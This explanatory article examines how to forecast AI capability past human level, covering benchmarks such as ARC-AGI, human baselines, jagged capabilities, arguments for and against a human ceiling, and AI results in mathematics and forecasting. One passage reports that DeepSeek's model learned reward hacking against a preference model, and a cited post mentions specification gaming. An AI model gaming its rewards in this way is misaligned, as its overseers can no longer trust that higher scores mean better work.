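# Forecasting AI capability beyond human-level performance

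## What is being forecast, and what "human level" can mean

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, usually a few years ahead. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for. Most forecasts compare AI with people at some point, for example by predicting that it will match a doctor by some year, replace a programmer, or reach "human level". The comparison is natural and often useful, but it goes wrong in predictable ways. This is partly because AI systems already outperform the best people at some tasks while failing at others that most adults can do, and partly because "human level" has several meanings, so the same system can qualify under one and not under another.

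### Benchmarks, baselines and compute

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can test a new system and compare its result with older ones. ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, is a typical example. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

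A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on a test under stated conditions. The frontier is the best result of any AI system at a given date. A test is saturated when the frontier is so close to full marks that scores no longer distinguish the best systems. Progress may well continue after that, but the scores no longer show it.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Recent cases have been faster. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it in one of two test set-ups, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,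 published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind both tests. Tracking the systems of 2028 will therefore require other tests.

The other basic quantity is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Forecasters like it because it depends on chips and budgets, which are easier to project than ability, and because models have tended to improve in a regular way as training compute has increased.

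### Adding a bit to today, or extending the trend

The simplest forecast, called zeroth-order, assumes that the future will look like the present, and for many quantities it is hard to improve on. The lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* give the example of deportations from the United States, which numbered 332,227 in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018 under a different president. A first-order forecast extends the past rate of progress, with reasons for any change in that rate. A forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still choose the wrong trend. Covid cases in February 2020 needed a first-order forecast, but the notes point out that someone extending the trend in free intensive-care beds would have expected little to happen.

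People tend to forecast AI by taking the best current system and adding improvements that feel reasonable. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt called this a zeroth-order forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), an essay he published a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 had surprised many people, and Minerva, an earlier model with unexpected mathematical ability, had surprised Steinhardt himself and many competitive forecasters. He argued that people's sense of what is "reasonable" is open to bias and too low when a field moves fast. He did allow that zeroth-order forecasting helps if done properly, because many people misjudge what existing systems can do. Many of the people whom ChatGPT astonished would already have been impressed by a model that OpenAI had released much earlier with a less friendly interface.

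Steinhardt set out to describe "GPT2030", a hypothetical system with the abilities, computing resources and speed that one would project for large language models in 2030. He drew on several kinds of evidence:

- scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's size, data and compute and its performance;
- projections of how much compute and training data would be available;
- the pace of improvement on particular benchmarks;
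- the measured speed of existing models, and how far parallel hardware could raise it.

Steinhardt forecast the compute used in the largest training run of 2030 by taking the geometric mean of two estimates, a published extrapolation of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a figure of 2.3 × 10²⁷ from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The result was about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 33,000 times what GPT-3 had needed in 2020. He then considered what might change the trend, chiefly a shortage of good training text, and widened his ranges to allow for it. For mathematics, he started from Minerva's 50% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best score on MATH had risen by more than 30 percentage points in one year, and he could name several easy improvements that nobody had yet made, such as reducing arithmetic errors.

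He concluded from this that GPT2030 would probably be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein design. He also expected it to work several times faster than a person and run in a very large number of copies. He called these his median bets and said they might be wrong. But he doubted that the system of 2030 would be only "GPT-4 but a bit better", given a projected 33,000-fold increase in compute over GPT-3. Some of the projected advantages, such as many copies of a model pooling what each has learned, were ones no single person has. He also saw no strong reason for abilities to level out at or below the human level.

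First-order forecasts can fail when the rate of progress changes, as it did on ARC-AGI. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of the test in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, a rise of little more than one point a year. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. The earlier rate was a poor guide because scores near the floor of a test can hardly move even if the underlying ability is growing. The method had also changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) credits the jump to a new kind of system that seems to search through chains of reasoning before it answers, and doubts that more compute on the older design would have produced it. Rates can also fall. The compute used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, but a footnote in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* compares two later record holders and finds only about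 a doubling. The hard part is often the second half of the definition, the reasons for a change of rate. Still, critics can check a measured rate more easily than a claim that a forecast "feels reasonable".

### Which humans, and on what terms

Someone who predicts that AI will reach human level at a task by 2028 might mean the level of an average person, a trained generalist with no special background in the subject, a working expert in the field, the best individual alive, or a team of experts who can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. The human range for a task is the span from a beginner or average person to the best person, and it can be very wide. People and teams at every level also do better with a week than with an hour, and cost more.

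In chess the distinction no longer matters, because the best programs beat everybody. In most fields it matters a great deal, as o3's result on the first ARC-AGI test illustrates. In the headline comparison, o3 scored 87.5% and crowd workers scored about 64%, which is a comfortable lead over that particular group, ordinary people whom researchers recruit and pay online.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) gave 946 people five puzzles each from ARC's public evaluation set, with no time limit per puzzle and three attempts at each. The average success rate was 64.2%, or 47.8% on the first attempt alone. About a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. Roughly ten people saw each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8% of cases. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private evaluation tasks scored 97% and 98%,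 and between them solved every task.

| Who | Terms | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crowd worker | one attempt | 47.8% | public |
| Average crowd worker | up to three attempts | 64.2% | public |
| o3, 6 samples per task | about $26 a task | 75.7% | semi-private |
| o3, 1,024 samples per task | about $4,560 a task | 87.5% | semi-private |
| o3, 1,024 samples per task | about $1,900 a task | 91.5% | public |
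| Two individual testers | working separately | 97% and 98% | private |
| About ten crowd workers per task | any one of them succeeds | 98.8% | public |
| The same two testers | answers pooled | 100% | private |

The 87.5% for o3 and the 64% for the average crowd worker come from different sets of puzzles. On the crowd workers' set, o3 scored 91.5%, so a fair comparison widens its lead by four points. It still scored lower than both individual testers, though they worked on a third set. Whether o3 was above human level therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

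To reach its top score, o3 attempted every puzzle 1,024 times and used 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on a hundred puzzles. Early commentary put the cost at roughly $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since repriced the run at $4,560 a puzzle, around 900 times the $5 or so it had paid people. The difference in time was much smaller. o3 took 13.8 minutes a puzzle in this mode, while the crowd workers averaged under seven minutes an attempt. Neither version of o3 that ARC Prize tested would have qualified under a budget of $5 a puzzle.

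That verdict was soon out of date. A year later, the newsletter article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* described the efficiency gains of OpenAI's next-generation GPT-5.2 on the same test as stark. A forecast of human level "at any price" and one of human level "at a person's price" can therefore come true at different dates, and a forecast that doesn't specify the price is neither of these.

People who build benchmarks often don't report the conditions under which humans were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test AI on images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks developers to report the number of participants, the testing conditions and any important difference between the human and AI tests. A human baseline can also include help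 from AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. The benchmark's own agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but the humans had access to a recent Claude model.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of human-level performance depend on both the benchmark and the sample of people. These samples are often small or chosen for convenience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a standard comparison with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least upper secondary education and get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The system's score is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. This is a sensible way to compare a system with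 ordinary adults, but it cannot measure further improvement once the system outperforms everyone in the sample.

"Superhuman" should mean better than the best people at a named task, under stated conditions of time and cost. Beating the average person is not enough. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also describes a harder standard, which takes the fewest actions anyone needed on each level at first sight and adds them up across levels, even where they come from different people. Beating the median does not show that a system beats this standard.

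### Ceiling, starting point, target

Human level enters forecasts in three different roles, and people slide between them without noticing.

Forecasters sometimes treat human level as a ceiling. They expect progress to slow or stop around the level of good human performance, perhaps because models learn from human writing, or perhaps only because anything higher is hard to picture.

Human level can also be a starting point for adjustment. The forecaster imagines a competent employee who is faster, cheaper and never sleeps, so the forecast stays close to that employee. Steinhardt expresses a model's output in years of human work, but he warns against picturing a "sped-up human". He instead describes a "sped-up worker" whose mix of skills may be counterintuitive.

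Human level can also be the target of a forecast, as when someone asks in which year AI will match people. Much of the field makes forecasts of this kind, using terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that outperform people at every task. The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap reflects a real difference, since automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But framing the question differently also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same.

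Human level can serve as a ceiling, a starting point or a target in a forecast, and each role calls for a different kind of criticism. Treating it as a ceiling makes a claim about the world, which evidence can support or undermine. Using it as a starting point is a habit of thought, which forecasters can correct by starting somewhere else. Human level may not be a relevant target, because the consequences people care about, such as AI that speeds up research or breaks into computer networks, depend on particular abilities at particular levels. A system can reach those levels well before it matches people at everything, or some time after.

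### Jaggedness

AI systems improve unevenly, which leaves them far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. This unevenness is called jaggedness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet scored low on two-dimensional puzzle games that ordinary people can solve.

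Some of that dip came from the test. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories, the score tripled. GPT-6 Astra was similarly sensitive, scoring 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. A gap in the profile may therefore be a real weakness or just a missing setting that can be fixed quickly, and forecasters should be cautious about basing predictions on the second kind.

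Because AI capabilities are jagged, a system that meets a forecast's target of "human level at everything" will have had time to surpass people at the tasks it mastered earlier. Let *tᵢ* be the date on which the frontier reaches human performance at task *i*, and let *T* be the latest of these dates, when AI first matches people at everything. If the system gains *rᵢ* a year at task *i* after *tᵢ*, its lead over people at *T* is *rᵢ*(*T* − *tᵢ*). For example, if AI reaches human level in mathematics in 2026 and at the last remaining task in 2032, it will have had six more years to improve at mathematics by the time it counts as "human-level".

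The lead vanishes only if all the tasks reach human level together, if progress on each stops at human level, or if the task has no headroom, meaning that the best human performance is already the best possible, as in noughts and crosses. If tasks have headroom and progress doesn't stop at human level, a system that is exactly human-level at all of them is close to impossible. Steinhardt made the same point, predicting that by the time models match people at a task like video recognition, they will probably be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking.

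A forecaster first has to settle, for each task, whether progress stops at human level. The next step is to choose a measure that can record performance above that of the best people. The forecaster places people on the scale only after choosing it, because a measure built around human scores tends to reach its maximum near the top human scores. The forecaster then extends the trend past the human scores, giving reasons for any change of pace, and works out what a system with the projected score could do, given its speed, number of copies and weaknesses. Finally, the forecaster writes the forecast so that events can prove it wrong, tests the method on past data, and grades the forecast when its date arrives.

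## Deciding whether human performance is a ceiling

Progress on some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, stops at the human level. The usual arguments for a ceiling on AI are much broader, and concern how language models learn and who judges their work. Each argument holds under certain conditions, so a forecaster has to find out whether those conditions apply to the task being forecast.

### The case for a ceiling

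In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. It scores well by matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the argument that such a model cannot beat its teachers. Suppose that *k* experts answered the questions in the training data, that each was equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model learns from them perfectly. Faced with question *x*, it will give answer *y* with the average of the experts' own probabilities:

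*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f₁*(*y*|*x*) + … + *fₖ*(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

Its expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, so it cannot be higher than the best expert's. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

Companies then train the model further on answers that people have written and on people's judgements of which answer is better. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, the performance of a model that copies human reasoning is "inherently capped" by the examples. Relying on human judges is also a problem, because a judge who cannot follow an argument can only reward it for looking correct.

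Finally, the task itself may allow little improvement. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and chance can keep it small even where nobody is close to perfect. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that if intelligence is largely a matter of prediction, uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can be. Small uncertainties grow as a forecast extends further ahead, until at some horizon they overwhelm it and extra computing power no longer helps.

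### What a model can learn from human text

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the imitation argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He suggests that the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A person can easily write such a list by multiplying pairs of primes. But a model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the number, which is far harder. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this for large numbers, but he argues that training rewards any progress towards it, well past the skill of whoever wrote the list.

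Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment showed. Its author observed the result, but a model has to predict it, and does better the more it understands about the subject. People may also spend days writing a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

Some readers accept Yudkowsky's conclusion but reject part of his reasoning. He calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. One critic replies that being a human is also an open-ended task, at which cleverer people do better. Another objection is that we can infer little from the difficulty of perfect prediction about how close a particular system will come to it. Defenders answer that the argument is only that training keeps rewarding improvement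 beyond the human level. That narrower claim is right, and it is enough to refute the idea that human text inherently sets a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect a model to far surpass the people who wrote its training text.

A model may also be more skilled than its output shows. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce that person's mistakes. She may be less error-prone than the person she plays, but the audience still sees the mistakes.

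Zhang and colleagues' chess experiment shows one way to bring out the extra skill. They trained small language models to predict the next character in game records drawn from a collection of about a billion games on Lichess, a free chess site. The models saw only the moves and results as text, without a board or the rules. Each training set excluded all players above a certain rating.

| Highest-rated player in the training data | Approximate rating of the model |
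|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | no clear gain over the data |

The theorem still holds, because the two successful models did not play moves in the proportions they had learned. The researchers turned down the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely option, until each model almost always played the move it rated most probable. This works like a vote among the players in the data. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a good move can collect more votes than any one blunder.

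Majority voting removes scattered errors but reinforces common ones. If 101 people choose between two moves and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a misleading position lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The moves in the 1500 data also varied less in the positions common enough to compare. The researchers warn that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. For the errors to cancel, the good move already had to be fairly common in the data.

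Human text also lets a model combine what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts, which the model could not have seen before. In one test, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. The model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could also do well when errors were less scattered, as long as each expert wrote mostly about what they knew.

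Abreu and colleagues distinguish both cases from a third, in which no single expert knows both of the facts needed to answer a question. For example, a cryptographer and a lawyer might have to work out together whether a ban on an algorithm is legal. A model that has learned from both might answer alone. This is a more interesting way to outperform an individual, and it could take a model well beyond any one expert in a field where nobody can read everything. But a team of the right people could often reach the same answers.

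### Learning without human examples

Self-play removes human examples from training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself (*Learning to Play*, 2026). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with AlphaZero.

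AlphaZero begins with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. Before moving, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. It uses this search to pick a move. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the result is scored under the rules as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards the choices from the search. Each new round of games uses the improved network.

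The history of computer chess gives no sign that human performance was a natural stopping point. Programs kept improving for two decades after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, was far stronger than any person. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

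Board games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a sceptic could treat them as a special case. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company brought part of the method to language models. It took an ordinary pre-trained model and skipped the usual training on worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave a reward *r*. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the rest of the group:

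*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, ignoring a separate reward for formatting. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns to reason in whatever way produced the right answers, without anyone showing it how.

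This raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. That was well above the average human competitor's score, although many competitors do far better than average. The method still started from a model trained on human text. It also needs some early success, because if all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and training can't favor one over another.

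The argument about human judges still partly applies where no program can check the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, DeepSeek used a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that too much training against this model can lead to reward hacking, in which the system learns to get higher scores without doing the job better. The company therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

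Even so, a system judged by humans can produce answers its judges could not, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

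### The mathematics of 2026

The clearest evidence against a general ceiling is that AI has solved problems people had tried and failed to solve. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

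In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. The proof shows that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

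More results followed, sooner than most forecasting surveys had expected. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that blow-up can happen without an outside force, as Tao recorded in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. An internal model found the argument and proof-checking software confirmed it, according to the Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

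Buckmaster disputes the credit for the September proof. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising approach without help. It would still be a proof that no person had completed, and the other results do not depend on it.

The famous successes are a poor guide to how far AI is ahead of mathematicians. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Nobody has given mathematicians the same 4,000 problems for the same length of time, so there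 is no human rate to compare with this one.

Some advances also relied on an existing human idea. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

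### Where people still led

In mid-2026, AI systems mostly lacked people's ability to learn quickly from experience. In July the research group Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which tests whether a model improves as it repeatedly plays a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign of improvement.

The gap between people and models in learning from practice had almost closed within five months. Benjamin Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. People were still slightly ahead, and one board game is a narrow test of learning. But a forecast made in July that assumed models do not learn from practice would have needed revision before the end of the year.

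Humans' lead looked wider in inventing new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to improve on an existing way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

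This comparison covers only one method, and it is demanding because most research ideas never become publishable successes, as this one did. Achieving 15% of the inventors' gain might still compare well with a typical researcher's attempt. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable introduced new ideas on a different task, training an image classifier as fast as possible, where two earlier models had mostly shortened the training schedule. On that task, the effect of every change on training time can be measured immediately, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

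AI can also speed up research without inventing much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Yet *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026, says that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. These skills are hard to train because it can take months to learn whether a research direction was good.

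### Deciding field by field

A forecaster can work through these considerations for any field, starting with headroom. Sometimes the best possible score is known. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. They score a model by the share of the gap it closes:

share closed = (model's score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

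If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the model solves 74%, the model has closed 63 of the 89 available points, or 71%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap across all tasks, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. A forecaster can put the best human score into the same formula to see how much room is left above human performance. But a perfect score may be unattainable. Some of Yi and Gosai's tasks define it as zero prediction error, which nothing can achieve if the data are partly random.

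When nobody knows the maximum possible performance, indirect signs can suggest that it is above the best human performance so far. The best people may still be improving, or a team may regularly beat its strongest member. A later program may also beat an earlier one that was already better than every human, as AlphaZero did in chess.

The forecaster then asks whether success can be checked without a human judge, for example by using a game's rules, a proof checker, software tests or the outcome of a forecast event. It also matters whether the system can get enough practice on problems hard enough to learn from, with quick feedback.

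If a task has almost no headroom above human performance, progress will level off at the human level, however good the checks and the practice are. If it has headroom, automatic checking and plentiful practice, the forecaster has no reason to predict a slowdown as AI passes the best people. Tasks that have headroom but rely on human judges or offer little practice are harder to forecast. For these, it makes sense to forecast slower progress with a wider range of outcomes, but not a halt.

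Noughts and crosses is a solved game, meaning that someone has worked out the best play. The rules identify the winner and a computer can play millions of practice games, but people can already play it perfectly, so human performance is the ceiling. Chess has the same advantages for training and leaves room to improve on human play. Silver and colleagues note that perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw. As programs approach perfect play, they draw more often, so their ratings bunch together even while their play improves.

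Mathematics leaves room for AI to surpass humans, since thousands of problems remain open, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, and an AI system can generate new statements and try to prove them. A forecast of AI's ability to prove stated theorems should therefore not assume that progress slows at the human level. Progress could be slower in deciding which theorems are worth proving or which theories are worth building, because those decisions still depend on human taste.

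### Forecasting world events

For forecasts of elections, wars and prices, reality does the checking. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that an event has probability *q*, given everything anyone could know at the time, and that the forecaster says *p*. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that the expected score is:

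(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, plus a term due to chance. Skill can reduce only the first term, at best to zero. For an event with a true probability of 80%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 and someone who says 70% averages 0.17. The most an AI could improve on the best human forecasters is therefore the part of their score that does not come from chance.

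The best human forecasters are superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares them with an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. A final step moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%.

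| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | ForecastBench update, 602 questions | Prediction-market set, 1,610 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | not tested |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | not tested |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1324 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.1258 |
| Market price | not tested | not tested | 0.1106 |

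On ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, the system and the superforecasters were statistically tied. The system was less accurate than the market price on the harder questions in the last column of the table. These results are a year old, so they are better read as a minimum for current systems' performance than as an estimate of it.

The table can't show how much forecasts could still improve, because nobody knows the true probabilities. If the more likely outcome of every ForecastBench question had an 87% chance, a perfect forecaster would have scored about 0.11, and the superforecasters would already have reached the limit. There is some evidence of room for improvement on the harder set. Alur and colleagues found that combining their system's forecasts with the market price gave better forecasts than either alone. Combining them could not have improved on the market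 price if it was already as accurate as possible, so the price left out some useful information.

Sotala argues that people are probably well short of the limit of forecasting accuracy. In a large tournament, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants predicting 100 days ahead. Most of the superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. Sotala also cites research suggesting that people can handle only about three causal factors in a mental simulation, whereas a computer could follow many more. What can be predicted also depends partly on the forecaster's tools. Weather forecasting, for example, was largely guesswork before modern meteorology.

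This is a good reply to Lawrence, whose argument shows that a limit exists without showing that people are close to it. Sotala's evidence has a similar weakness, because the gap between superforecasters and everyone else shows that most people can be beaten but gives little indication of how far anyone could surpass superforecasters. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier finding that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Chance may far outweigh anyone's skill over such long periods.

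The other difficulty is that forecasting systems can't practice as quickly as chess programs, which can play another game immediately. A question about next year's election takes a year to resolve, and the election can't be rerun. Developers can train and test on past events instead, but the answers tend to leak into the material the system uses. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their system's search results contained information from after the supposed date of the forecast.

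Even a real lead takes a long time to confirm. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. AI will probably pass the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but the margin is likely to be small compared with its lead in chess. Anyone who assumes that AI will improve at forecasting as fast as it did at mathematics in 2026 would expect too much.

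## How fast AI has crossed the human range before

If AI progress does not stop at the human level, it matters how long AI takes to pass through the range of human ability. A forty-year crossing would give people a long period in which machines are useful but beatable, while a three-year crossing would leave little time between the first signs of competence and a system that beats everyone. Forecasters have argued for almost twenty years about whether to expect a slow or a fast crossing.

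### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that AI would cross the human range quickly. He says people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because other humans are the only minds they deal with. He draws a longer line that starts with mice and chimpanzees and continues far beyond Einstein, and he places the two humans almost side by side. In his view, their brains have the same parts and differ only by "engine tweaks". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

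The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this picture into a forecast in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He imagined AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. It would then pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts responds with evidence that suggests human ability varies widely. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Both examples include only people good enough to be in the field, so the full human range is wider. AI programs also took decades to progress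 from weak to excellent play in several board games.

Yudkowsky compares brain designs and AI Impacts compares results, so the two sides are partly measuring different things. Similar brain designs imply a fast crossing only if small differences in design take little engineering work to produce, which AI Impacts disputes. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving a brain were extremely hard. A machine is likewise easier to damage than to improve, because breaking a random part usually makes it worse and nobody can make it better by adding parts at random. Even a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but it would not necessarily be easy for an engineer to turn the first into the second.

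This objection also weakens AI Impacts' own evidence. If people would vary widely in any case, a tenfold gap between researchers is weak evidence of how long a machine would take to cross it, as AI Impacts accepts. Drawing the scale doesn't settle the question either. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates a gradual rise with an invented scale that puts a rat at 10, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. An AI improving steadily on that scale would spend more than twice as long in the human range as below it, while one improving steadily along Yudkowsky's line would pass through the human range almost at once.

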